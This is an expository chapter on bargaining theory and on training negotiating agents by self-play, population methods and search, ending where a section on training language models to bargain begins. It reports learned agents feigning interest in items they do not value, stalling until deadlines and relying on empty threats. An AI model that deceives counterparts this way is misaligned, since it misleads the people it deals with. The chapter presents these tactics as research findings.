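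One equilibrium has simple formulas. The buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4. To see why the buyer's formula is a best response, note that the seller's asks are then spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid *b* by a cent, it wins some extra sales, each worth *v* − *b*. It also pays half a cent more on every sale it was already making, and the number of those sales is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The two effects cancel when

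v − b = (b − 1/4)/2

which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning yields the seller's formula.

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. A buyer with a limit of $1.60 therefore bids about $1.48, a seller with a limit of $1.40 asks about $1.52, and they miss a sale worth 20 cents. A sale would benefit both sides in half of all pairings, but it happens in only 9/32 of them, or 28 per cent. The missed sales are the least valuable ones, so the proportion of money lost is smaller. The expected surplus is 9/64, about 14 cents, which is about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6, about 17 cents.

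The game has other equilibria. In one, buyers with limits of at least $1.50 bid exactly $1.50, sellers with limits of at most $1.50 ask the same, and everyone else makes an offer that cannot succeed. This equilibrium captures 75 per cent of the available surplus. In another, every buyer bids $1 and every seller asks $2, so they almost never trade.

Even the best of these equilibria requires the parties to stick to the rules. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that in 7/32 of pairings the offers reveal that a sale would benefit both parties, but the rules forbid it. If the parties expected to reopen negotiations in these cases, they would have less reason to make a serious offer the first time.

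### Why changing the protocol cannot remove the loss

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the loss is not a defect of sealed offers. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who care only about expected monetary gain. Their values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a known interval, and the two intervals overlap. No protocol then has an equilibrium that meets all of these conditions:

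- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- No outsider adds money.

The uniform case shows why. Suppose a protocol produced a sale whenever *v* exceeds *c*. A buyer with value *v* would then buy with probability *v*. A buyer with a slightly higher value, *v* + *e*, could act as if its value were *v*, buy just as often on the same terms, and gain *e* more from each purchase, so its expected gain must be at least *ve* higher. Adding up these steps from zero gives a buyer with value *v* an expected gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must average at least 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but the sales create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply at least the other 1/6.

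This argument holds however the parties exchange offers, as Myerson and Satterthwaite show with the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any protocol, we can imagine a mediator who privately asks each side for its value and then plays that side's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. A party would gain nothing by lying to the mediator, because that would be the same as choosing a worse strategy in the original game. Every equilibrium therefore has an honest equivalent with the same outcomes, so if no honest protocol is efficient, no protocol is. Ausubel and colleagues show that longer haggling does not help if both sides discount at the same rate, because a late sale then counts in the calculation like a sale that happens with a probability below one.

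In the uniform case, sales completed under any voluntary, unsubsidised protocol must create an average surplus of at least 1/2. Efficient trade averages only 1/3. Giving up the sales with the smallest gains raises the average while losing the least surplus, and giving up all those with gains below 1/4 raises it to exactly 1/2. The linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game gives up exactly these sales, so no equilibrium of any such protocol produces more surplus.

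| Rule, with both values uniform on 0 to 1 | When a sale happens | Chance of a sale | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer | *v* ≥ (1 + *c*)/2 | 25% | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *v* ≥ 1/2 ≥ *c* | 25% | 75% |
| Sealed offers, linear equilibrium | *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4 | 28% | 84% |
| Broker maximises its own profit | *v* − *c* ≥ 1/2 | 12.5% | 50% |
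| Efficient trade with an outside subsidy | *v* > *c* | 50% | 100% |

The broker in the fourth row controls the only channel for trade and keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that such a broker profits by restricting trade further. A company that runs a marketplace for negotiating agents might have the same incentive.

A designer can relax one of the conditions by accepting some missed trades, paying a subsidy, forcing people to take part, or giving up truthfulness, according to Aldridge (2026) in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. The revelation principle implies that giving up truthfulness does not restore efficiency if the parties play an equilibrium. Adding traders is more promising. Ausubel and colleagues report that with *m* buyers and *m* sellers in one market, the inefficiency shrinks in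 proportion to 1/*m*², so ten times as many traders on each side cut it to roughly a hundredth.

The original theorem does not limit how large the loss can be. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best feasible mechanism always secures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the two distributions, and that for some distributions its share is arbitrarily close to half. Earlier work had shown only that this worst-case share was between 31.7 and 73.6 per cent. The best mechanism is tailored to the distributions and may be complicated. Liu and colleagues also review a much simpler rule, in which a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Other researchers have shown that this rule always secures at least 1/*e* of the possible gains, about 37 per cent, and have found cases where it secures no more than about 44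 per cent.

### When the theorem does not apply

If every possible buyer value is at least as high as every possible seller cost, and both sides know this, a fixed price between the two ranges always leads to a sale. Suppose sellers' costs range from $1.00 to $1.40 and buyers' values from $1.60 to $2.00. At a fixed price of $1.50, everyone gains, and nobody has a reason to lie because the price does not depend on what anyone reports. If a negotiation fails under these conditions, private information alone cannot be the reason.

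For example, a fixed price of $1.15 would always have produced a sale between the seller and the buyer who had either $2.00 or $1.30 to spend. Half of those negotiations failed only because the protocol let the seller choose the price. A test of negotiating agents should therefore report whether the ranges of the buyer's and seller's limits overlap. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) drew these limits from ranges that never overlap, so the theorem does not explain the few deals that their language models missed.

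The theorem also depends on its other conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with each equally likely. The ranges overlap, but a price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale because neither party can have a value between 1 and 3. Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may also be possible when the two values are correlated. If the parties know each other's values and are unsure only about each other's patience, any price between the values allows efficient trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can also be possible when the parties dislike risk enough, or when their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay.

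Ownership also matters. When two partners share an asset and one must buy the other out, neither knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so exaggerating the asset's value could backfire. If the partners' values are uniformly distributed, an efficient buyout is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79 per cent of the asset.

Private information about quality can make matters much worse by preventing trade altogether. Suppose a used car is worth *s* to its owner, who alone knows *s*, and 1.5*s* to the buyer, with *s* uniform on 0 to 1. At any price *p* up to 1, only owners with *s* below *p* will sell. Their cars are worth *p*/2 to them on average, and therefore 0.75*p* to the buyer, who loses money at every price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other mechanism can do better in this case, even though every car is worth more to the buyer than to its owner.

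### Screening buyers and signalling by delay

A seller who can make several offers can use them to separate buyers, which is called screening. Suppose the seller with a limit of $1.00 can now lower its price after each refusal, both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, and the buyer is equally likely to have $2.00 or $1.30. In the solution that Ausubel and colleagues give for two types, the seller asks $1.37 and then $1.30. A $2.00 buyer gains 63 cents by accepting at once. Waiting a round would give it 70 cents, which is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 cents now, so it has no reason to wait. If the buyer refuses the first offer, the seller learns that the buyer has only $1.30.

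The seller earns an average of 32 cents this way, compared with 50 cents when it could make only one offer. Being able to make more offers hurts the seller because a $2.00 buyer knows that the price will drop if it refuses. But the total surplus rises from 50 cents to 63.5 cents, out of a possible 65. A seller that can commit to never lowering its price therefore earns more, though the commitment reduces the total surplus.

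Faster bargaining weakens the seller further. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first price falls below $1.31. The economist Ronald Coase predicted in 1972 that if a monopolist selling durable goods can make offers in almost instant succession, the price starts close to the lowest buyer's limit and the sale takes place almost at once. The prediction is firm when that limit is clearly above the seller's cost. When the gap can be arbitrarily small, there are also equilibria with long delays and high prices. Real agents may also take longer to agree than a model predicts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that language models bargaining with private demand information averaged 2.98 rounds, against 1.25 in equilibrium.

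A buyer can also signal a low value by delaying. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, a player who refuses an offer chooses how long to wait before making the next one, and cannot receive another offer until then. If the seller thinks a $2.00 buyer is likely enough, it opens at $1.53. The $2.00 buyer accepts, while the $1.30 buyer waits for about 5.6 rounds and then offers $1.14, which the seller accepts. The wait is just long enough that a $2.00 buyer would not gain by doing the same.

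Waiting works as a signal only if the buyer can't be reached during the wait. Once the buyer starts to wait, the seller knows the buyer has only $1.30, and both would prefer to settle immediately. If they could, a $2.00 buyer would start to wait too, and waiting would no longer show that a buyer has only $1.30. When the parties can keep talking, a buyer may prefer to reveal nothing. Ausubel and colleagues describe a "silence theorem" for cases where offers come quickly and strategies take a simple, stationary form. In these cases, the informed side never makes a serious offer, because it would reveal a high value that the seller could exploit.

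### How much talk can convey

A bargainer gives up less by stating its limit than by waiting. Economists call talk cheap when it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be verified. The sender in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) can reveal only which interval its number falls in, and a small example shows why.

With a bias of 0.1, the sender wants the receiver's guess to be 0.1 too high. If the receiver took exact claims at face value, the sender would always add 0.1, so the receiver cannot believe exact claims. If the sender instead reports only whether the number is above or below 0.3, the receiver guesses the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender with the number 0.2 would like a guess of 0.3. The only lie available would move the guess from 0.15 to 0.65, which is further from 0.3, so the sender tells the truth.

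As the sender's bias grows, the lower interval shrinks, and it disappears when the bias reaches 0.25. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

A more basic problem is that buyers want a low price whatever their limit, so a seller has no reason to believe what they say about it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a type self-signalling if that type, and no other, wants the listener to believe the speaker is that type. In their example, a job applicant who would be unhappy in the wrong job has good reason to be honest about her ability. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claims. A buyer's claim about its limit is uninformative for the same reason. Talk can still affect bargaining if, for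 example, claiming to have little interest might cause the other side to leave.

Farrell and Rabin also note that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker has no reason to make them informative. They find this implausible among people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. It is more realistic for agents that learn to use a message channel from scratch, because they start without a shared language. Even informative talk is part of the protocol, so in equilibrium it cannot overcome the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. Evidence that the other side can verify is different because it removes some of the private information.

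### Bargaining solutions for hidden types

The parties still have to choose among the protocols that are feasible. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended the Nash solution to this problem in 1972 by treating each possible type as having its own claim. Their formula multiplies the gains of all types, each raised to the power of its probability. For a seller with a known limit of $1.00 and a buyer equally likely to have $2.00 or $1.30, it is

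(seller's gain) × (gain of the $2.00 buyer)^½ × (gain of the $1.30 buyer)^½

Among fixed prices that both buyers can afford, the formula's value is largest at about $1.19, which leaves the poorer buyer 11 cents. If the formula used the buyer's average gain, the price would be $1.30 and the poorer buyer would get nothing. The exponents also ensure that splitting one type into two identical types, each with half the original probability, does not change the answer.

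Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, instead bases his solution on virtual utility, which adjusts a type's payoff for the cost of deterring other types from imitating it. In the uniform sale, when this cost counts in full, a buyer with a value of 0.6 has a virtual value of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Selling to this buyer more often makes imitation more attractive to every higher type, so the protocol has to offer those types better terms to keep them honest. After a suitable change of units, the ordinary Nash solution is both the utilitarian and the egalitarian choice. Myerson's solution has the same property when virtual utilities replace actual ones.

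Both solutions are for parties who already know their own types. Parties who can commit earlier have better options. Before Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had shown that a mechanism can elicit honest reports, be efficient and need no subsidy if the parties join before they learn their values. In the uniform sale, a symmetric version gives each side an expected gain of 1/12 of a dollar, about 8.3 cents, compared with 7.0 cents from the sealed-offer game, so both would agree to join.

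Many traders would want to leave once they know their values. A buyer with value *v* expects to gain *v*²/2 − 1/12, which is negative when *v* is below about 0.41, so about four in ten buyers would expect to lose by taking part. Two companies that expect to trade many different items could sign such an agreement at the start, but they would then have to stop their agents from withdrawing from negotiations that looked unprofitable.

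### What learning agents may lack

These results assume that both sides know the distribution of values and play their parts of the same equilibrium. Separately trained agents may do neither. Suppose a buyer uses the linear bidding formula, while a seller has learned to ask $1.50 if its limit is at or below that price and $2.00 otherwise. Each plays its part of a different equilibrium, so they trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $1.625 and the seller's is at most $1.50. They capture 63 per cent of the possible surplus, compared with 84 per cent if both had followed the linear equilibrium and 75 per cent if both had followed the $1.50 one.

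A fixed price avoids much of this problem because each side accepts if the price suits it, whatever it believes about the other. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson that, under some technical conditions, fixed prices and lotteries over them are the only balanced mechanisms in which honesty is always best and nobody regrets taking part. In the uniform sale, a fixed price captures 75 per cent of the surplus instead of 84. Whoever sets the price still needs a rough idea of the distributions, because a badly chosen price would produce few sales.

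*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem to a wider class of theories of play, in which the parties need not predict each other correctly. Agents can still exceed the theorem's limit on surplus if they do not consistently pursue their own interests. Farrell and Rabin report an experiment in which people who could talk before bargaining achieved more surplus than the theorem allows, and they conclude that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

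Two agents trained to submit their true limits in the sealed-offer game would likewise capture the full 1/6 of a dollar, an average of 8.3 cents each. But this arrangement is easy to exploit. A buyer facing an honest seller does best to bid $1 plus two thirds of the amount by which its value exceeds $1. This raises the buyer's average gain to 11.1 cents and lowers the seller's to 3.7 cents, about half of what the seller would get in the linear equilibrium.

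## Training negotiators by self-play, populations and search

Exact solutions, such as the linear bidding formulas, exist only for very simple games. For larger games, researchers train agents through repeated negotiation and then examine what the agents have learned. The partners an agent practices with affect what it learns as much as the learning algorithm does.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

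Much of this research uses one game, in which two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own values for the items. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every type of item is worth something to at least one of them, and some type is worth something to both. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and if they fail to agree, usually within ten turns, both get nothing. Here is a small example:

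| | 1 book | 2 hats | 3 balls | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of each to Player 1** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| **Value of each to Player 2** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Suppose the players divide the items without regard to their values. Player 1 takes the book, a hat and a ball for 5 points, and Player 2 takes the rest for 4. If Player 1 instead takes only the two hats, Player 1 scores 6 and Player 2 scores 10. Moving one ball to Player 1 then changes the scores to 7 and 8. Among single divisions, the one scoring 6 and 10 is both the Nash and the utilitarian solution, and the one scoring 7 and 8 is the egalitarian solution.

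The players in this game can also create value by finding out who wants what, whereas the price in the sale only moved money from one side to the other. But a player can end up with less by being honest than by lying. Player 2 has no use for hats, yet it can pretend to want them and then give them up in exchange for everything else.

The game is too large to solve by listing every situation. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues estimate that the first player alone can face about 13 trillion distinguishable situations.

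### Imitating people, then practising for points

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations in which paid online workers played this game in written English. They then trained a neural network to predict, word by word, what a person would write. This imitation model wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

They improved the model in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, in which one copy of the model practised against another. After each conversation, the algorithm made the learning copy's words more likely if that copy scored above its running average, and less likely if it scored below. The other copy stayed fixed, because when both learned, their messages drifted away from human language.

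The second improvement was planning by rollouts. Before each turn, the agent generated 10 possible messages, simulated the rest of the negotiation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

The table gives average scores over all negotiations, counting a failure as zero.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deal rate | Score against people | People's score | Deal rate with people |
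|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues count it as a success that the agent with both improvements outscored its human counterparts. But its principal would have been no better off than with the plain imitation model, which earned 4.7 points against people. Harder bargaining raised the agent's average score in completed deals from 6.2 to 8.0, but 43 per cent of its negotiations with people failed. The agent often repeated the same demand in different words, which succeeded with the imitation model, but many people preferred to take nothing rather than give in.

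The agents also learned to feign interest in items they did not value. In one negotiation, only the two hats were worth anything to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball, then settled for the hats alone and scored all 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training data were generally honest.

### Binding offers and cheap talk

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), agents learned a similar game from scratch, without human language, across 64 million practice negotiations. Self-interested agents were rewarded with their own points, and prosocial agents with the two sides' total. Agents had one, both or neither of two communication channels: proposals, which became binding if the other side accepted, and strings of arbitrary symbols, which were never binding.

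Self-interested agents learned to bargain by exchanging proposals. They demanded a lot at first and then compromised, and the middle half of their results fell between 81 and 95 per cent of the highest possible total. They averaged 75 per cent when they could exchange only symbols, no better than the 77 per cent they reached with no communication. Prosocial agents averaged 99 per cent with symbols and 95 per cent with no communication.

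Cao and colleagues tested whether the symbols carried information by training a separate program to guess the agents' hidden values from their messages. For prosocial pairs, it guessed the second agent's values correctly 81 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent without the messages. For the first agent's values, it did little better than 20 per cent. The second agent had learned to report its values, and the first to work out the best division. For self-interested pairs, the messages revealed almost nothing about either agent's values.

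The results fit the theory of cheap talk, in which ignoring all messages is always an equilibrium, but they do not show that self-interested agents can never use cheap talk. These agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a liar, and Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play would make messages more credible. Prosocial agents avoid the central difficulty of bargaining because they maximise the same total and so have nothing to dispute.

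The experiment also exposed a problem with fixed deadlines. When every game lasted exactly 10 turns, one agent could stall until the end and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept or get nothing. Cao and colleagues fixed this by drawing each game's number of turns at random, from 4 to 10.

### Where simple learners end up

Simpler learners make it easier to see why training produces a particular division. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) uses a version of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer can offer either an even split of $10, which the responder always accepts, or $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. A responder that adjusts its policy to earn more always becomes more willing to accept the $2, because rejecting it earns nothing.

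The proposer does better with the unfair offer only if the responder accepts it more than five times in eight. If the responder starts out accepting it less often than that, the proposer shifts towards the even split. The responder then sees few unfair offers and has little chance to learn to accept them. Whether play settles on the unfair offer or the even split therefore depends on which player adjusts first.

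Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, studied how outcomes depend on starting points with an algorithm called follow-the-regularized-leader. It adds up what each choice would have earned so far and moves towards the best ones, with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. They proved that with a standard choice of reference, two such learners always approach an equilibrium of the ultimatum game when offers come in fixed steps. In their experiments, the responder's share of a $1.00 surplus ranged from 5 to 80 cents, depending on the starting strategies and the algorithm's settings.

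Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share of a dollar in steps of 10 cents, and the least the responder will accept is 40 cents with probability *p* and 30 cents otherwise. Offering 40 cents earns the proposer 60 cents for certain, while offering 30 earns 70 cents with probability 1 − *p*. The proposer therefore prefers to offer 40 cents if *p* is above 1/7. Once it always does so, the responder never receives a lower offer, so it loses nothing by being willing to refuse one and has no reason to change. A small chance of refusal can therefore sustain a much better deal for the responder than the nearly worthless one that standard theory predicts.

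The learners in this study could see what every possible choice would have earned, which real negotiators cannot. Kamp and colleagues also prove only an extremely large upper limit on learning time, although the learners settled within 8,000 steps in all the one-round experiments.

Other learning rules produce different results. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of each action's long-run value and updates the table after every reward. *Decoding fairness* (2024) models two Q-learners that take turns as proposer and responder and choose among mean, even and generous offers. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that such learners generally become fairer when they give more weight to past experience and future rewards. But *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) found that when every agent in a group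 was learning, their strategies usually drifted towards offering nothing and accepting offers of nothing. Proposers moved towards the lowest demand among the responders, and agents lowered their strategies faster than they raised them.

Learners can also practise against scripted opponents. A common script lowers its demands as a deadline *T* approaches, so that by time *t* it has made a fraction (*t*/*T*)^(1/*c*) of its maximum concession. Halfway to the deadline, a stubborn script with *c* = 0.2 has made 3 per cent of its maximum concession, and a soft one with *c* = 2 has made 71 per cent. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks that learned to exploit such scripts. Against opponents that answered concessions with concessions, the same kind of network learned to cooperate, sometimes by making threats that would have left it worse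 off if carried out.

### Growing a population of policies

An agent that practises with a single partner learns that partner's habits. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, a method from 2017, builds up a varied set of opponents instead:

1. Give each player one starting policy, such as making random moves.
2. Simulate every pairing of the players' policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
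3. Use a solver, a rule such as Nash equilibrium, to choose a mixture of the policies in the table.
4. For each player, train a new policy to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the table and repeat until they bring little improvement.

The fourth step is ordinary reinforcement learning because the opponents do not change during training.

The Nash demand game shows how much the starting policies and the solver matter. Suppose two players claim shares of a $1.00 surplus, and each starts with the single policy of claiming 30 cents. The best response is to claim 70, so the method adds that policy for both. The table now looks like this, in cents, with the seller's payoff first:

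| | Buyer claims 30 | Buyer claims 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller claims 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 70 |
| **Seller claims 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium the seller gets 70 cents, and in another the buyer does. In a third, each player claims 70 cents with probability 4/7, so both get nothing in about a third of negotiations and each averages only 30 cents. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the players coordinate so that each gets 70 cents half the time and averages 50.

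The method stops here without trying a claim of 50, because no other claim does better than 30 or 70 against any mixture of the two. But if the players start with random claims between nothing and a dollar, the first best response is to claim 50, and they end with an even split. A player's regret is the amount it could gain by switching to its best response. Regret is zero both in the even split and in the equilibrium where one side takes 70 cents, so low regret is no evidence of a fair or efficient agreement.

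Li and colleagues therefore tried solvers from bargaining theory, including the Nash bargaining solution described earlier. They first tested the solvers on Colored Trails, a game in which three players trade coloured chips to move towards a flag. Five of the six solvers that brought the players closest to a Pareto-optimal result were based on the Nash solution.

### Searching without knowing the other side's values

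The best-response step is difficult when the opponent's values are hidden. An exact calculation would work out the probability of every set of values the opponent might have, which takes too long in a large game. Li and colleagues instead train a network to guess the opponent's values from the agent's own values and the offers so far. The network learns from practice games in which the simulator has access to the opponent's true values.

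On each turn, the agent uses this network to plan ahead by tree search, a method also used in chess and Go programs. In each simulation, it samples possible values and a possible policy for the opponent, then plays the negotiation forward. A second network suggests promising moves, and a third estimates the final score so that the simulation can stop early. After many simulations, the agent makes the move the search tried most often.

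The agent also updates its beliefs about which policy the opponent is following. Suppose it initially considers two policies equally likely. After a refusal, a stubborn policy repeats its demand 90 per cent of the time and a more flexible one 30 per cent of the time. If the opponent repeats its demand once, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the stubborn policy from 50 to 75 per cent, and a second repetition raises it to 90 per cent. This updating works well only if the real opponent resembles some policy in the population.

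Search helped considerably in tests against computer opponents. The agent did about as well with a trained guessing network as with the exact probabilities. Even after 20,000 games, an agent trained without search never caught up with the search agents against the strongest of three opponents.

Li and colleagues then had people play for money, some against five agents and others against each other. They selected four of the agents from more than 100 they had trained with PSRO: two for their own scores, one for the highest joint score and one for the most equal results. The fifth had learned by self-play without search. The 129 people who played against the agents faced them in random order and played 547 games in all. The other participants played 483 games.

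| Counterpart | People's average score | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6.93 | n/a |
| Self-play agent | 5.86 | 6.50 |
| First competitive agent | 5.14 | 5.49 |
| Second competitive agent | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 |
| Fair agent | 7.39 | 5.98 |

People reached a deal in 96.2 per cent of games with agents and 99.8 per cent of games with each other. Li and colleagues emphasise that the fair agent and its human counterparts averaged 6.69 points per player, statistically comparable to the 6.93 averaged by two people. But the points were split unevenly, and a principal represented by the fair agent would have received 5.98, almost a point less than people earned negotiating with each other. The self-play agent earned the most for itself, although with roughly 110 games per agent, its lead over the fair agent could be due to chance.

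The study also doesn't test the Nash bargaining solution as a solver, because the four PSRO agents used other solvers. The cooperative and fair agents did use the Nash product in their search, instead of their own score. That may explain why they left people better off than the other agents did, but Li and colleagues also selected them differently from the others.

### Empty threats and subgame-perfect equilibrium

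PSRO often uses Nash equilibrium as its solver, which can fill the training mixture with empty threats. Suppose a buyer threatens to refuse any share of the surplus below 80 cents, and the seller gives in and offers 80. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the seller cannot gain by offering less and the buyer never has to carry out its threat. But the threat is empty, because the buyer would lose money by refusing an offer of 20 cents. A policy trained against this buyer still learns to give in to the threat.

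A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, a part of the game that could be played as a game of its own. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, compute one by solving the smallest subgames first, fixing those results and working back to the start. To do this, they store the simulated game as a tree of moves instead of a flat table. Adding every new policy everywhere would soon make the tree unmanageable, so they add each one only at a few decision points where the expected gains are largest.

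They tested the method on Bargain, a version of the item-division game with private outside offers. Each player has a secret set of items that it receives if negotiations fail. It may disclose whether that set is worth more than 5 points. Either player may also walk away, and delay slightly reduces all payoffs.

When the tree grew at four or eight decision points per round, regret fell to near zero faster with subgame-perfect equilibrium as the solver than with Nash equilibrium. The difference was statistically significant in three of the comparisons at those settings (*p* = 0.006, 0.007 and 0.021), but results were less consistent with other numbers of decision points. Konicki and colleagues suggest that strategies built on empty threats are easy to exploit in the full game and so make poor training opponents.

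### Adding beliefs

Subgame perfection rules out fewer empty threats when information is hidden. Suppose a seller with an outside offer worth 2 points threatens to walk away from a deal worth 4. The threat is empty whatever the buyer's outside offer is. But if the seller doesn't know that offer, it cannot tell which of several points in the game tree it has reached, and none of those points can start a subgame. Subgame perfection therefore does not test the seller's decision separately.

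A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies what each player believes and does at each decision, and every choice must be the best one given those beliefs. At any decision the players can reach by following their strategies, the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all buyers have good outside offers and always demand 6 points, while the other buyers demand 6 points half the time. A seller who hears that demand must believe with probability 2/3 that the buyer has a good outside offer.

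Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after a demand that no buyer was ever supposed to make. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use a definition of equilibrium that ranks all possible courses of play by plausibility. A course of play drops in rank only when a player makes a move that its strategy never makes. At each decision, the player may give positive probability only to the most plausible courses of play that fit what it has seen.

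Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that poker programs made well known. The original method plays a game against itself many times and shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better. It gives no weight to a decision that the opponent's strategy never leads to, so empty threats can survive there. PBE-CFR makes two changes:

- It evaluates each decision as if play had reached it, using the player's current beliefs about what happened before.
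- After each round, it rebuilds the plausibility ranking and updates all beliefs. It uses Bayes' rule where play can lead, and elsewhere divides probability equally among the most plausible explanations.

Konicki and colleagues prove that PBE-CFR converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Bargaining is not zero-sum, so the proof does not cover it. For games that are not zero-sum, the evidence comes from experiments on a modified card game. Payoffs in that game were on the order of 10, and the most a player could gain by changing one decision averaged about 0.01.

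In Bargain, the new solver showed no clear advantage over Nash equilibrium. Nash did slightly better with four decision points added per round, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium did slightly better with eight. Konicki and colleagues suggest that hidden information soon disappeared from their simplified trees because players often disclosed their outside offers, leaving little for players to form beliefs about. The solver helped more in another card game, where one player has to move in every round without seeing the other's latest move. Its advantage in bargaining may depend on how much is still hidden in the later rounds.

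### Choosing a method and recognising its failures

The choice of practice partner involves a trade-off. A model of human behaviour keeps the agent's language natural but may give in too readily. Self-play needs no human data, but the agent may learn habits that only its own copies share. PSRO provides more varied partners but requires training a new policy for each side in every round, and tree search adds computation to every move. All of these methods need a simulator or a live partner. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts PSRO to fixed records of past play and tests it on an item-division game with datasets too small to cover most strategies.

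The builder must also decide what the agent should maximise. A prosocial agent, which maximises the joint total, is easy to exploit. Cao and colleagues trained self-interested agents in a community where five of the ten partners were prosocial. When a self-interested agent moved first and communicated by proposals, being able to tell its partners apart raised its share of the points available to it with prosocial partners from 82 to 100 per cent.

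Training can collapse to a single convention, such as one side always taking everything. Deal rates are then high, but the division no longer depends on what the players want. When Cao and colleagues trained self-interested agents that communicated by symbols, a program could predict 94 per cent of the accepted proposal from the item pool alone, and adding the messages did not improve its accuracy. For prosocial agents, the messages raised accuracy from 57 to 80 per cent. Repeating the training from different starting points also helps detect such conventions, because each run may reach near-perfect agreement on a different division.

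Agents that overfit to their training partners do worse with unfamiliar counterparts. Lewis and colleagues' strongest agent scored 8.3 points against its practice partner but 4.6 against people. Messages can also take on meanings specific to one partner. When Cao and colleagues paired one prosocial agent with five partners, each pair used the symbols differently, with correlations between pairs of only about −0.2 to 0.3. A builder should keep some counterparts out of training for testing, since even a large population can share the same habits.

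When bargaining stalls, negotiations run longer and fail more often, and deals bunch just before the deadline. Average scores that leave out failed negotiations can hide this. In negotiations with people, Lewis and colleagues' strongest agent averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. It scored higher than that model in completed deals but reached a deal less often.

However, players are sometimes right not to agree. If both players in the example with one book, two hats and three balls had outside offers worth 8 points, no division would give each of them that much, and they should walk away. If their outside offers were worth 3 points each, walking away would forgo a deal that both would prefer. A builder who knows both sides' values in the simulator can count only the second case as a failure of training.

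## Training language models to bargain for profit

Large language models can haggle in fluent English, but they often do it badly. As buyers, they may make a first offer close to their budget, give in after a turn or two, or offer more than they have. In 2026, several research groups tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, using the profit from each negotiation as the reward.

### Turning a negotiation into a training task

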